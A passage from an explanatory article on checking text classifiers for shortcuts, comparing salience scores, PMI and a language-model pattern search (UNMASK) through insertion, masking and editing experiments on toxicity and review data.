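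| Source of the terms | Average change when inserted | Average change when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled salience scores | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| PMI | +0.31 | −0.22 |
| Published identity terms | +0.06 | −0.12 |

This is good evidence that the model responds strongly to the terms the analysis found. The two experiments also support each other because they have different weaknesses. The classifier never saw the mask token in training, which could account for part of the drop from masking, but insertion adds only real words. Inserting a word at random can produce an odd sentence, but masking starts from comments that people wrote.

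The advantage over PMI is less impressive than it looks, since five of the ten terms are on both lists. The overall averages differ by 0.10, so the other five salience terms must have raised the probability by about 0.20 more, on average, than the other five PMI terms. Ebert and colleagues also didn't test random words, which would have shown how much inserting or masking any word changes the output.

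Pezeshkpour and colleagues included such a control in a study of hateful and offensive tweets. Their pooled scores had identified some unlikely tokens, including "you", "the" and several punctuation marks. Masking "you" changed the predicted class in 13.6 per cent of the tweets that contained it, and masking "the" did so in 12.7 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for masking a random token. A common word can occur several times in a tweet, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the averaged gradients and IG, which had done so badly on planted words, had identified tokens that affected the output.

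A developer can check some findings without running the model. In a plot of the toxicity data, Ebert and colleagues noticed a tight group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These comments are automatically generated and make up more than 1 per cent of the test set. Anyone can confirm that share by counting them, even if the scores that drew attention to the group are unreliable. The count shows a flaw in the dataset, but not how much the model relies on the phrase.

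Other findings rest only on a reader's judgement. Ebert and colleagues picked out 28 misclassified comments whose predictions looked puzzling, and searched for training comments with similar top tokens. For one harmless comment that ended in "ck", the results included swear words broken up with punctuation. The salience lists suggested a reason for the error in 22 of the 28 cases, and PMI did in 20. Ebert and colleagues say this difference may not be significant, and acknowledge that what counts as a good reason is subjective. The explanation for "ck" is plausible, and removing "ck" from the comment would test whether the explanation is also faithful.

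### What the checks cannot show

A large effect doesn't mean something is wrong with the model. The ten terms on the salience list were swear words and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", which a toxicity classifier should react to. The checks confirm that the model is sensitive to these terms, but they don't show that it ignores the context or uses the terms as a shortcut.

The average for a list of terms can also hide a large effect from one of them. The identity terms raised the probability of toxicity by only 0.06 on average, but one term could have raised it by 0.30 and the other twelve by 0.04 each. A developer should be suspicious, because in an example from Ebert and colleagues, the model gave a 0.85 probability of toxicity to a comment that merely called something disrespectful to gay people and everyone else.

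Above all, the checks don't test tokens that never made the list. The effects of +0.41 and −0.34 would be the same if the model had ten other dependencies that Grad-L2 always missed. A developer who had run the IMDb analysis with IG could have tested every top token, confirmed every effect, and still not known about the ratings.

Giving people access to the model doesn't solve this either. Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked nine graduate students to find words that had been made to predict the label, such as a common first name. The students saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews per task and could test the model on their own texts. They found only 31.6 per cent of the planted words with IG highlights, despite querying the model about 22 times per task, and 47.0 per cent with training-feature attribution. The sample is very small, but the result illustrates that people can test only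 the words they have thought of.

One response is to search for candidates without salience scores. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read unlabelled training texts and propose patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. It then uses statistical tests to select the patterns associated with a particular label. A language model edits texts to remove each selected pattern while preserving the meaning relevant to the task, and the researchers measure how the classifier's output changes.

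Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on pairs of sentences. The edits confirmed that a BERT classifier used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model relied on one of the ten, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by about 10 in the data. This supports Ebert and colleagues, who prefer salience scores to word statistics because a model doesn't necessarily learn every correlation in its data.

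In a set of online comments, the ten tokens with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named any of the eight identity groups in the benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns covered six of the eight, and the edits indicated that both models used them. Ebert and colleagues' ten salience terms, from a different dataset, were also all insults and swear words. A list of the highest averages favours strong, frequent cues, so a group name with a weaker effect on the model might not make the top ten even if every score were right.

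This search also has gaps. It didn't recover the groups "male" and "female". An edit that removes one pattern can also change other features of the text, so the measured effect may be too large. In film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 sentiment patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. They expected this because sentiment words are central to the task. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a model that relied heavily on such words might still have found equivalent ones in the edited text. The search also can't propose patterns based on a text's topic or style, because no short program captures them.
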